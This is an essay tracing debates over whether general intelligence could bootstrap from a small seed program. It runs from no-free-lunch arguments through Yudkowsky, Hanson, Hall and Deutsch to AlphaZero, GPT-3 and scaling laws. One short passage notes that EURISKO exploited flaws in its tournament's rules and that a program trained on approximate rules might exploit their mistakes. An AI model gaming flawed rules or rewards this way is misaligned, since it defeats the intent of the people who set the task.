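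Yampolskiy cites the theorems to argue that a general search for new minds would be impossible, because the searcher would have no information to narrow it. But the theorems give every possible rule equal weight, and almost all of those rules have no more pattern than a list of coin tosses. Fewer than one long list in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list. In a world of coin tosses, no learner could do well and science would be impossible. Our world has regularities, which give the searcher the information that Yampolskiy says is missing.

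Solomonoff's predictor avoids the theorems by giving more weight to shorter programs. This is also a bias, but a very broad one, and it depends on the programming language. If a program that translates one language into another takes 5,000 bits, switching languages can increase the limit on mistakes by as much as 5,000. Those 5,000 bits are a small amount of built-in knowledge for a learner that can eventually predict any computable sequence, so having a bias doesn't force a learner to be narrow. But such a weak bias leaves far too many programs to consider. A stronger bias shortens the search, but someone has to know enough about the world to choose a good one.

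### Whether a learner can acquire a new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that learning cannot give anyone a fundamentally new concept. Fodor thought of learning a concept as forming a hypothesis and testing it. Suppose someone is trying to learn a made-up word that means "red and square". To test the hypothesis that the word means this, the learner must already be able to think of things as red and square. The learner discovers which concept goes with the word, but could already express that concept. Fodor concluded that people's basic concepts must be innate.

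If this is right, a seed program must be able to express every concept it will ever have before it learns anything, which seems to require a massive seed. Some machines do have this limit. A perceptron whose detectors each cover only one square can't represent parity, so no amount of training will teach it to compute parity.

The usual reply accepts that a learner can't express more than its language allows, but points out that a language able to express everything computable can be very small. In some minimal languages, a program that can run any other program takes only a few hundred bits. McAllester puts the point as an equation. If *h* is a program in Python, a popular modern programming language, and *I* is an interpreter that runs Python programs on a more basic language called assembler, then

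length of *h* in assembler = length of *h* in Python + length of *I*.

The interpreter is the same size for every program, so anything with a short description in Python also has a fairly short one in assembler. Each language can express everything the other can.

This answers Fodor's argument about what a learner can express, but it doesn't help the learner find what it needs. AM and EURISKO worked in Lisp, which can express any computable concept, but they stopped finding new ideas because useful definitions became extremely rare as definitions got longer. McAllester observes that Python works much better for programmers than assembler, although the two are equivalent in theory, and suggests that Python makes good programs easier to find.

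A learner can also improve its own language in this way. Suppose a concept takes 100 bits to define, so that Levin search would multiply the running time by about 10<sup>30</sup>, but it consists of five 20-bit parts, each useful enough for the learner to recognise when it finds one. Finding each part separately multiplies the running time by about a million, or five million for all five. If the learner then gives each part a three-bit name, it can write the whole concept in 15 bits and has only 32,768 combinations to try. It has learned nothing new in Fodor's sense, because its original language could already express the concept, but it can now find a concept that would previously have taken far too long to find.

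That is about as close as these results come to describing how bootstrapping could work, and it depends on the parts being useful separately. If none of the five is useful until all of them are in place, the learner can't recognise one when it finds it and is back to searching through 2<sup>100</sup> programs.

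## 2000 to 2013: One missing insight, or a very large program?

In the 2000s, the people who still wanted to build a general intelligence disagreed about how much was missing. Some thought that AI researchers lacked a few deep insights, and that a small team with those insights could write a working seed program. Others expected any working program to be enormous. Critics doubted that either group had a method. Yudkowsky took part in many of these arguments, and his position drew on the first two views.

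### What Yudkowsky meant by seed AI

Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as a few equations explain the motion of the planets. Researchers picked one feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, built a program around it and expected the rest to follow. Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a body, whose organs depend on one another. A heart does not chase prey, but a person cannot hunt without one. Many parts of a mind might likewise be worth little until the others are in place.

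This is a hard case for any program that collects useful parts one at a time, and evolution has the same difficulty. Yudkowsky's example is an eye that needs separate genes for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene occurs independently in a fifth of the population, only one individual in 3,125 has all five. Evolution can build such a system only if each new part is useful alongside the existing ones, whereas human designers can plan several parts together.

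Yudkowsky described five levels of organisation, each built on the one before: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. To show how much the mind does without people noticing, he asked readers to imagine a triangular light bulb. He pictured a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. In less than a second, his mind had selected shape as the important part of "triangular", turned a flat figure into a solid one, and rounded its edges because sharp glass is dangerous. A program that stores "light bulb" only as a symbol has no means of doing any of this.

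Yudkowsky also used addition as an example. Suppose nobody knew how addition works, and a team tried to make a computer add by entering every sum of two 32-bit numbers as a separate fact. The team would need 2<sup>64</sup> entries, about 18 billion billion, while a circuit of fewer than 200 logic gates does the same job. Yudkowsky meant this as a warning about projects that store knowledge as lists of statements, as Cyc did. It also shows that a task can look enormous only because nobody has found the right mechanism, which is a point in favour of missing insights.

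Readers often took seed AI to be a shortcut. Yudkowsky wrote that it was "not a cheap way to achieve AI", because a program can improve only what it understands, and a weak program understands very little of itself. He expected the programmers to do nearly all the work at first, and described four stages of self-improvement:

1. The program applies fixed routines, as an optimising compiler does, and stops when they have nothing left to change.
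2. It searches for improvements, but each equal gain multiplies the computation it needs.
3. It always has small improvements to try, but only the programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds.
4. Some of its own improvements let it see new kinds.

A program without a good deal of intelligence would never leave the first stage, so Yudkowsky accepted much of the objection that no method was known. He thought bootstrapping from an unintelligent core was possible in theory, since evolution had done it, but said that nobody could rely on it. The seed therefore had to be a crude general intelligence already. His paper described what such a seed might contain but did not present a working program.

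### The baby bootstrap

In April 2005 an anonymous reader asked Slashdot what had happened to the "baby bootstrap". As a graduate student in AI, the reader had heard it called the holy grail of military applications, a computer that would need only a text terminal to learn like a child with a very good memory. The US defence research agency DARPA had spent "a small fortune" on the idea, and the internet now offered far more to learn from than anyone had expected, but the reader saw no significant progress in thirty years. Several people replied that they had never heard the term, and one asked whether it wasn't just seed AI.

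The reader suspected a lack of money, and named Cycorp and a project called Mindpixel as poorly funded. Mindpixel's founder replied that he had paid for all of it himself. The project had collected nearly two million short statements and questions and measured how often people judged each one true. "Doors often have handles or knobs" scored 0.97, and "Snails are insects" scored 0.14. More money would have bought more statements, but another commenter pointed out that Cycorp was not short of funds, and Cyc had not learned to read either.

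A second explanation was that computers were too slow. One commenter estimated what it would take to match a brain:

100 billion neurons × 1% active × 1,000 signals a second × 100 processor cycles per signal = 10<sup>14</sup> cycles a second.

That is about 25,000 times the speed of a 4-gigahertz desktop processor of the time, so the commenter thought the failures of the 1980s had been inevitable. An engineer trained in robotics replied that people had been saying this since the 1970s, and that in twenty years speech recognition had become perhaps 10 to 20 times better while computers had become roughly a million times faster. The million was an exaggeration, since the two clock speeds given for comparison, 6 megahertz and 4 gigahertz, differ by a factor of less than 700. Still, the reply shows that faster hardware had done little for the methods people were using. It doesn't show that they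 had enough compute, because a method might need a certain amount before it works at all, and nobody in the discussion had 25,000 processors to test this.

Others argued that people can program what they do consciously, such as algebra, but don't know how they recognise an object or understand a sentence. A Stanford-trained computer scientist who ran a team in DARPA's race for driverless vehicles reviewed the main approaches and concluded that "nobody has a clue how to do strong AI". Expert systems stored rules that people had struggled to write. Formal logic worked only after someone had found the right way to state the problem. Neural networks and simulated evolution improved a score, so whoever wrote the scoring rule had already put the answer into it.

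The last point goes too far. The rules of checkers determine who has won without containing a good strategy, and Samuel's program still learned to play well. But the point is partly right, because nobody had a scoring rule for general intelligence. In the reply that was easiest to turn into an experiment, a commenter proposed something close to one, a prize for the shortest program that prints a large collection of natural text. To compress text well, a program must be good at predicting what comes next, and the commenter cited an argument that reaching 1.3 bits per character would indicate artificial intelligence.

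Another commenter thought the comparison with babies was misleading. A baby starts with the results of millions of years of evolution, handles real objects, and has parents who teach it. Raising a child to age three takes about three years of adult labour. The commenter added that DARPA had little reason to pay for a computer that knew as much as a three-year-old, since it already had access to thousands of 18-year-olds.

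### Why AGI became a separate field

A small group of researchers thought there had been little progress because hardly anyone was trying. Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) gave their work its name, usually shortened to AGI, to distinguish it from the "narrow AI" that made up most of the field. They complained that other researchers treated general intelligence like a perpetual motion machine, although no known law of physics rules out general intelligence.

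Goertzel and Pennachin's disagreement with the mainstream was partly technical. They thought that solving narrow problems separately contributed much less to solving the general one than most researchers assumed, because the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it into a whole mind. They had learned this from their own system, Novamente, which combined ideas from several branches of AI. Simply connecting different kinds of modules did not work, and they had to reinvent most of the ideas to make them fit together.

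Peter Voss, who ran a company trying to build an AGI, gave a more sociological explanation in the same book. He guessed that 80 per cent of AI researchers did not believe in general intelligence as a single ability. Of those who did, 80 per cent thought human-level AI was impossible or very far off. Of the rest, 80 per cent worked on specialised projects, which brought quicker commercial and academic rewards. Of those still left, 80 per cent had a poor idea of what they were building. That leaves one researcher in 625. Voss called this a caricature with more than a grain of truth.

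Neglect can explain why there were few attempts, but not why those attempts had failed. Goertzel and Pennachin listed several ambitious projects besides Cyc, including the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation computers, and admitted that none of the approaches in their book had been "terribly successful yet". The book's contributors also disagreed about what to build. Voss thought a small core of learning abilities would be enough, and that a designer could save a lot of work by leaving out inessential complexity. Yudkowsky thought that leaving out things that only seemed inessential was one of the field's worst habits. The serious forecasts the editors had heard for general AI ranged from five to ten years at the most optimistic to centuries at the most pessimistic.

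### Hall's arguments for and against

While the AGI researchers were choosing designs, Hall asked whether any learner could keep improving without limit. He called this hypothetical ability universality, by analogy with computers. Even a very simple computer can run any program that a more complicated one can, given enough time and memory, and Hall wondered whether learning has a similar threshold.

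Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but there are clear limits to the ideas they can form, and no chimpanzee will ever build an artificial chimpanzee mind. People learn in set phases, as with language, and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. No known creature improves its own intelligence at an accelerating rate, so Hall thought believers in universality had to explain how it could work.

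The record of AI research was equally discouraging. The obvious way for a program to extend itself is to write more code, but automatic programming, a strong field until about 1980, then almost disappeared. The main approach that remained was genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection. It stalled at a limited level of complexity, much as EURISKO had. Hall's remaining argument against universality was based on inductive bias.

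On the other side, Hall cited Solomonoff's predictor, which has no fixed ceiling, and compared building a mind to reproduction. Living cells copy themselves, though someone who had seen only factories, which can't, might conclude that nothing could. Similarly, a mind may be able to use its existing concepts to build new ones. Hall wrote that a small animal eats in nibbles and a large one in gulps, but given time the small one could have eaten all the same food. This weakens the argument from past failures but doesn't provide a way to build such a mind.

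Evolution is better evidence, because it faced the problem that stopped AM. The number of possible changes grew as organisms became more complicated, yet evolution continued past single-celled life, so something must have kept the search manageable. Hall hoped that someone would find the technique and adapt it for software. But evolution had billions of years, with survival as an external check at every step. Its success shows that a blind process can eventually produce general intelligence, but does not show whether one could do so with a practical amount of compute.

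Hall also argued from the gap between humans and their relatives. About as many humans are born every eight hours as there are chimpanzees in the world, roughly 100,000. Neanderthals had brains 10 per cent larger than ours, but their technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years, and they disappeared from Europe within about 6,000 years of modern humans arriving. Hall inferred that people have a general learning ability that Neanderthals lacked. Better language or larger social groups might also explain the difference, and Hall warned that some of his information about Neanderthals was already out of date.

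Hall found the scientific community the most convincing example. An individual forgets, gets stuck in old ideas and dies, but science has no obvious upper limit. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines, which should be able to do whatever science can. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement could begin only once there were many AIs at the level of research scientists. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than many people feared.

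Hall's argument is sound but limited, because every member of the scientific community already has general intelligence. It covers what might happen after a bootstrapping method has worked, but not how to get the first member. It also doesn't follow that several minds are needed. Hall wanted a community because it can try many biases, but a single program could also keep several conflicting theories and test them all. Yudkowsky had made the related point in 2002 that people solve hard problems in groups because they can't build one bigger person, and that AIs may not have that limitation. Hall's argument does support a need for variety and for experiments that can prove a theory wrong.

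Hall also predicted that early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. He based this on how poorly automatic programming was doing at the time, which turned out to be a bad predictor.

### Whether minds improve by insights or by details

The economist Robin Hanson also doubted that a few insights would be enough. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts. Their main subject was whether a single AI could quickly become more capable than the rest of the world. The answer depends partly on whether a mind's ability comes mainly from its architecture (its general design) or its content (the knowledge and skills it has built up).

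Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help its engineers make better tools. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to improve their own ability to improve computers. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in San Francisco. The team had the right insights decades early and used its own inventions. But it did not become radically more productive, even at improving those inventions, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

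In 2010 Hanson added a comparison between minds and cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let one town suddenly outperform all the others, because a city works well when people get a great many details right. He thought minds were similar, with parts that depend on one another in so many ways that nobody could know enough to redesign a whole mind at once.

Yudkowsky agreed that the parts were interdependent but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought intelligence came mostly from architecture, and that architecture was mostly a matter of deep insights. In his view, knowing many things mattered much less than being able to learn them. His main evidence was the step from apes to humans. A human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the front of the cortex about six times. People produced a technological civilisation without needing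 a brain or genome a thousand times bigger.

He also argued that Engelbart's loop had been too weak, because better software left the engineers' brains unchanged. An AI that redesigns its own way of thinking would be different, and he compared it to reinvesting interest. If someone spends the $10 a year that a $100 bond pays, the total received grows in a straight line:

*y* = *m* · *t*

After thirty years it is $300. If the interest buys more bonds at the same rate, growth depends on how much there already is:

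d*y*/d*t* = *m* · *y*

The $100 then becomes about $1,700. Yudkowsky did not claim that such equations could predict what an AI would do, and he accepted that a program that rewrites itself might gain almost nothing, as an optimising compiler does. Hanson objected that real growth involves dozens of factors, many of which slow it down, and that anyone can produce explosive growth on paper by choosing two that speed each other up and leaving out the rest.

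Yudkowsky pointed to visible flaws in human thinking as proof that there was room for improvement. Hanson answered that a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. The flaws do show that better minds are possible, but Hanson was right that they don't show that a few insights would produce one. The comparison with apes is stronger, but it doesn't separate architecture from content as cleanly as Yudkowsky needed. By his own account, people's brains have hardly changed since modern humans appeared, while their knowledge has grown enormously. A brain slightly different from an ape's made that growth possible, but the growth then took tens of thousands of years.

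### A thousand narrow parts

In August 2010, commenters on LessWrong debated whether general AI was hard to build because of its size or because no one knew a method. One of them, komponisto, agreed with most of what Yudkowsky said about the dangers of AI but expected general intelligence to take a century or two rather than decades. Komponisto thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues treated it like a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, so that a few people might have an insight and suddenly build it in a basement. Komponisto saw it as more like colonising Mars, a daunting job but essentially one of engineering.

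Another commenter said this was a poor analogy. People can list what a Mars colony requires, such as rockets, fuel and life support, and work on each item separately, but nobody knew how to do that for AI. Someone else suggested that a person might work out a list for AI later.

komponisto thought the list was already fairly clear, and that a general intelligence would be a suitable collection of thousands to millions of narrow AI components. Its Kolmogorov complexity was probably too high for a few people to hold the source code in their heads. This is the clearest statement of the size reply, in which each part is ordinary and the difficulty is the number of parts.

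But it doesn't quite answer the objection. Engineers can divide up a Mars mission because they know what each part must do for the others. The people designing the life support, for example, can take as given the mass that the rocket must deliver. A list of things people can do, such as playing chess and booking flights, doesn't show how to divide a mind into parts or what those parts should pass to one another.

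Yudkowsky criticised the same weakness. He asked what would happen after someone had built a thousand narrow components, besides "then a miracle occurs". According to komponisto, nothing mysterious has to happen, because a machine with enough abilities would affect the world at least as much as a person does. A version with only 900 components might be at the level of "a chess-playing, web-searching squirrel". The human brain, komponisto argued, also consists of many specialised modules and only feels like a single flexible thing.

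A machine like this could be extremely useful, but it might still fail the test of spread. Its thousand separate skills give it no obvious way to acquire another, so someone would have to build each new one. If one component can learn new skills in any area, that component is the hard part, and the other 999 are helpful but not essential.

Yudkowsky then asked whether a thousand species with a thousand different abilities would equal a human if they cooperated, and if not, what else was missing. One commenter was inclined to say yes but suspected that this answer depended too heavily on the word "cooperate". Another noted that archer fish can shoot down insects with water and chameleons can move their eyes independently, and couldn't see how any number of such talents would add up to the ability to read.

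Komponisto answered that the animals could match a human if a powerful enough optimisation process controlled how they cooperated. This meant the process that builds the machine, which need not be intelligent. Programmers might do it, or trial and error might, as in natural selection. A critic called the answer circular, misunderstanding it to say that many small modules become intelligent when something intelligent directs them.

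The clarification removes the circularity, but it leaves a problem for the builder. Natural selection organised simple parts into a mind over an immense period. A programming team that wants to finish sooner needs to know what organisation it is looking for, and komponisto had no description of one. The reply about size reasonably explained why nobody had succeeded so far, but it did not give anyone a way to begin.

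### How much design fits in a genome

Yudkowsky had rejected komponisto's upper figure, millions of parts, by citing an argument from his colleague Carl Shulman about the size of the human genome. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can be any of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is

3.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 = 6.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or about 775 megabytes.

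If a person's inherited design has to fit into 775 megabytes, the part that makes people intelligent must take up less than that. The same DNA also contains the design for the liver and the skeleton, and long stretches of it are repetitive or have no known function.

If the genome's 775 megabytes were divided among a million components, each would get 775 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. With a thousand components, each would get 775 kilobytes. The whole genome has room for about 25,000 programs the size of Samuel's checkers player. It could therefore specify thousands of substantial parts, but not millions unless most of them were small variations on a common pattern.

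The limit is about six times Turing's estimate of a billion digits. At 40 characters a line, it is about 19 million lines of code, far more than one person can remember but within the range of large operating systems. The argument gives the size reply some support, because a seed program as large as the genome would be massive compared with narrow programs, but it also makes the reply less discouraging, because software companies write programs of that size.

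The size of the genome also shows how little of an adult mind can be inherited. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, or some 16,000 for every bit in the genome, so DNA can't list them individually. It can only supply rules for growing a brain and for changing its connections in response to experience.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had used the genome in a similar way that month, and the biologist PZ Myers attacked him for it. A genome can build a brain only inside a living cell, in a developing embryo, where proteins fold and cells signal to one another. The 775 megabytes alone would not be enough.

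One answer is that the Kolmogorov complexity of a design includes whatever is needed to decode it, so the decoder adds to the total. It probably doesn't add much here, since the genome describes most of the cell's machinery. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that the laws of physics might also contain information about how to build brains, because people could only observe a universe that allows them to exist. But the same laws also produce worms and rocks, and the known equations of physics are short, so it is hard to see how they could contain much of the design.

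Physics folds every protein in a growing brain, but a computer simulating that growth from DNA would have to calculate each step. So although the genome limits the length of the program, it gives almost no indication of how much compute the program would need.

The environment is a more serious gap. One commenter guessed that a normal upbringing would add only a few more bits. That might be true of what a brain needs to develop physically, but a child who grew up without other people would have no language, no arithmetic and no science. The 775 megabytes are a limit on the child machine, and whatever the child later learns from other people is additional.

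The same arithmetic helps with the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters. Recording the position and new letter of each difference takes around 10 bits, so the full list takes about 45 megabytes, not counting longer insertions and deletions. Most of these differences probably have nothing to do with intelligence. The last step to a human mind was therefore short, as Yudkowsky said, but only for an animal that already had the rest of a chimpanzee's design. AI researchers in 2010 had nothing comparable to start from. Knowing that a working program fits into 775 megabytes does not help anyone find it, because the number of possible programs of that length has nearly two billion digits.

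### Deutsch's missing philosophy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, thought that more computing power and more narrow programs were both irrelevant. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that nobody was any better at programming a general intelligence than Turing would have been. He regarded even the term AGI as a way of explaining away failure, saying the field had needed a new name because people had started calling chatbots, search engines and game-playing programs AI.

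Deutsch had no doubt that artificial general intelligence was possible, because brains are physical objects and a general-purpose computer can in principle simulate any physical process. According to io9's summary of his essay, *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, AI researchers needed a breakthrough in understanding how people think, and would have to get it from philosophy. He thought a single idea might be enough, though it would have to be one of the best anyone had ever had.

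Deutsch's *Creative blocks* (2012) argued that general intelligence differs in kind from other abilities, and that programmers cannot specify it the way they specify everything else a program does. A program that converts temperatures has a definite correct output for every input, but nobody can write down the correct output for a program meant to invent a new scientific theory without already having the theory.

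But people can sometimes specify a test without knowing what will pass it, as they can with factoring. Hutter's AIXI completely specifies a general agent without mentioning any particular theory the agent should discover. Deutsch was right that nobody could define creativity by listing its results, but this doesn't mean ordinary programming can't produce it.

A reader of *Creative blocks* made a related objection on LessWrong, arguing that finding a new solution must involve some kind of search and that experience with similar problems can make the search more efficient. On this view, the field needed better learning and search algorithms, which many AI researchers were already working on.

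Deutsch's account of creativity came from the philosopher Karl Popper. The editor's introduction to Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, summarises the view that scientific theories are "bold conjectures" that people test against evidence but do not derive from it. This explains how science gets rid of bad ideas. Popper's philosophy does not supply a procedure for producing good ones, which a programmer would also need because there are far too many possible conjectures to test them all.

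## 2012 to 2026: Recognition networks become general models

In 2012, the year Deutsch called for a breakthrough in philosophy, three researchers in Toronto made a breakthrough in photograph recognition. Their program was narrow, and sorting photographs did not suggest a route to general intelligence. But the same approach, training a large neural network on many examples with fast hardware, later worked on games and then on ordinary text. The networks trained on text could do many things that nobody had specifically trained them to do.

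### Networks that find their own features

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, reprinted from 2012) describes a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It learned from 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled for ImageNet, a public image collection. The first five layers passed small filters over the picture, so a filter that detected an edge in one corner could detect one anywhere. Three more layers combined the results into a probability for each category. Training determined the values of all 60 million of the network's parameters.

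The training method, backpropagation, starts from the error in the network's answer and works backward through the layers. For each parameter it calculates a slope, which is how much a small change would affect the error, then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. These slopes, which Friedberg's machine lacked, solve much of Minsky's credit-assignment problem.

The neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. It was trained with backpropagation, which had been well known since 1986, so the main changes were more labelled pictures and faster hardware. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for computer games.

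The network also invented its own features, which Samuel had wanted his checkers program to do but never achieved. Other researchers soon asked whether those features were useful outside the contest. *DeCAF* (2013) took them from the 2012 network and tried them on other visual tasks. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014), Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues ran a broader test with a similar network, OverFeat. They gave OverFeat pictures, took 4,096 numbers per picture from one of its last layers, and trained only a simple classifier on those numbers. Like a perceptron's output unit, the classifier computed weighted sums.

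This worked on tasks increasingly unlike the original one. The classifier identified 69.0 per cent of indoor scenes, compared with 64.0 per cent for a rival system whose detectors took weeks to select and train. It identified 61.8 per cent of birds from 200 species, compared with 56.8 per cent for the best earlier method, and 86.8 per cent of flowers from 102 categories, compared with 80.7 per cent. It did less well at finding pictures of the same sculpture.

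So ability had spread, but only from some pictures to others, and people still had to supply labelled examples for every new task.

### Forty-four million games of chess

AlphaZero, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, without human examples. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it did this. Its neural network took a position as input and produced a probability for each move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

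Before each training move, the program ran 800 simulations from the current position. They favoured moves that the network rated highly and that earlier simulations had not tried often. The share of simulations that went to each move gave a second set of probabilities, **π**, which was usually better than the network's first impression because it came from looking ahead. The program played both sides until the game ended with a result, *z*. Training then adjusted the parameters *θ* to reduce

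(*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ *π<sub>a</sub>* log *p<sub>a</sub>* + *c*‖*θ*‖<sup>2</sup>,

where the sum runs over the possible moves *a*. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search, and the third discourages very large parameters.

Suppose the network gives two moves equal chances, but 600 of the 800 simulations choose the first. Training pushes that move's probability from 50 toward 75 per cent. The next search therefore starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which the network then learns. Samuel's program had checked its formula only against the same formula applied further ahead, whereas AlphaZero's predictions were also trained to match the results of actual games.

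AlphaZero began with random moves and played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, so one chip would have taken about five years. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), the final version of the paper, reports that AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew 839. It examined 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million.

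AlphaZero needed a game's exact rules to work out the position after each simulated move, tell when the game was over and decide who had won. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) uses Herbert Simon's term "well-structured" for problems like this, which have a definite test of success and a known set of moves. Medicine has no such rules from which a program could calculate how a patient will respond to a treatment. If people wrote approximate rules, a program that practised with them millions of times might learn to exploit the mistakes in them, as EURISKO exploited the flaws in its tournament's rules.

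*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on machine learning in games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. That is true of the method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only its own game. The chess network chose among 4,672 possible moves on an eight-by-eight board, while shogi needed 11,259 on a nine-by-nine board. The shogi network therefore started from random parameters and used nothing learned from the 44 million games of chess.

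### Why predicting text trains many skills

The next advance came from predicting text, a task with no formal rules. A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half and 2 bits if it was one quarter. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next tokens.

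Predicting text can require many different skills because texts cover so many subjects. A model needs some arithmetic to predict the end of "48 plus 76 is" and some translation to predict the next line of a bilingual phrasebook. If Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box continued "The box was in the pen, so the boy climbed", a model that treats the pen as a playpen would give "in" a higher probability as the next word than one that treats it as a writing tool. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes text as offering a "natural" mixture of tasks, so people don't have to prepare a separate set of examples for each one.

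Text also provides far more guidance than the rewards and punishments Turing worried about, which carry at most one bit each. Every token corrects the model by picking out one of about 50,000 possibilities, and because a person wrote the text, the correction comes from outside the model.

### GPT-3 in 2020

Brown and colleagues at the company OpenAI tested how far this could go with GPT-3. It was a transformer, a kind of network that calculates, for each token, which earlier tokens to draw information from. It had nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but more than 100 times as many parameters.

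To give GPT-3 a task, the researchers wrote an instruction in its input, usually with 10 to 100 solved examples, and let it continue the text. This method, called few-shot learning, did not change the model's parameters.

When given examples of addition, GPT-3 solved every two-digit problem, 80 per cent of three-digit problems and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A model with 13 billion parameters solved only about half of the two-digit problems. Memorization can't explain much of this, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating. In another test, the researchers defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, and GPT-3 wrote a sentence about people who "screeghed at each other" for several minutes.

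GPT-3 answered 71.2 per cent of the questions on a trivia test correctly, slightly more than the best system built for that purpose. But it reversed the letters of a word correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a refrigerator.

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training. They thought tasks with invented words were probably new to it, but that it must have learned to translate during training. Either way, it could do a far wider range of tasks than any earlier learning program. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop whose participants found it remarkable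 that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more text.

On a standard collection of newspaper text, GPT-3 was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20.5 equally likely words. That is about 4.4 bits per word, or roughly 0.8 bits per character. In 2005 a Slashdot commenter had cited an argument that 1.3 bits per character would indicate artificial intelligence. GPT-3 easily beat that figure but still had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a refrigerator, so the threshold was too easy to meet.

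### What was large

Training a network of this kind takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working backward to find the corrections takes twice as many. For GPT-3 the total was

6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

The program text was tiny by comparison. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, later published nanoGPT, which can train a smaller model of the same general design with about 600 lines of Python. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, that is about 192,000 bits. The count excludes large software libraries, but much of their code makes the arithmetic run quickly on particular hardware.

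Young American children hear about 6 million words a year on average, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). By comparison, GPT-3 processed about 225 billion words in training, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

| What might have to be large | GPT-3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Program text | About 600 lines in a later, compact version | Slightly shorter than Samuel's checkers program |
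| Learned parameters | 175 billion, or 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each | About 450 times the human genome |
| Supplied text | 300 billion tokens | What a child would hear in nearly 40,000 years |
| Compute | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations | A century of work at 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second |

The last row uses the Slashdot commenter's estimate of the speed needed to match a brain, which equals that of 25,000 desktop processors from 2005. One such processor would have needed 2.5 million years. At least for this method, the commenter who blamed slow computers for the failures of the 1980s therefore had a stronger case than the people who replied acknowledged.

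Yudkowsky had expected a seed to need many specialised parts that people would design to work together. GPT-3's designers instead repeated one arrangement of layers 96 times and left the specialisation to training. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a LessWrong essay, had predicted something like this. It argues that a general learner's initial code can be very small compared with what it learns, and that this is true of the human brain. Its best evidence is an experiment in which researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part learned to see, though not quite as well as the usual one. This supports Turing's hope that a child machine could start out nearly blank, although GPT-3 needed vastly more text than any child hears.

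### How loss falls with size

Researchers had reason to expect that a bigger model would work better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that the loss falls in a regular way as the number of parameters, the amount of text or the compute increases, provided that the other two don't hold it back. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form as

*L*(*C*) = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + *A* · *C*<sup>−*α*</sup>.

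Here *C* can be any of the three quantities. *L*<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that remains however large *C* gets, for example because the text itself is unpredictable. *A* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The original paper left out the floor. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes that later researchers added it because it fitted the results better.

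The exponent *α* is small, about 0.05 for compute in the 2020 paper. At that value, ten times as much compute reduces the part of the loss above the floor by only 11 per cent, and halving that part takes about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times as much. Brown and colleagues extended the trend by another factor of 100 in compute with GPT-3 and saw almost no departure from it.

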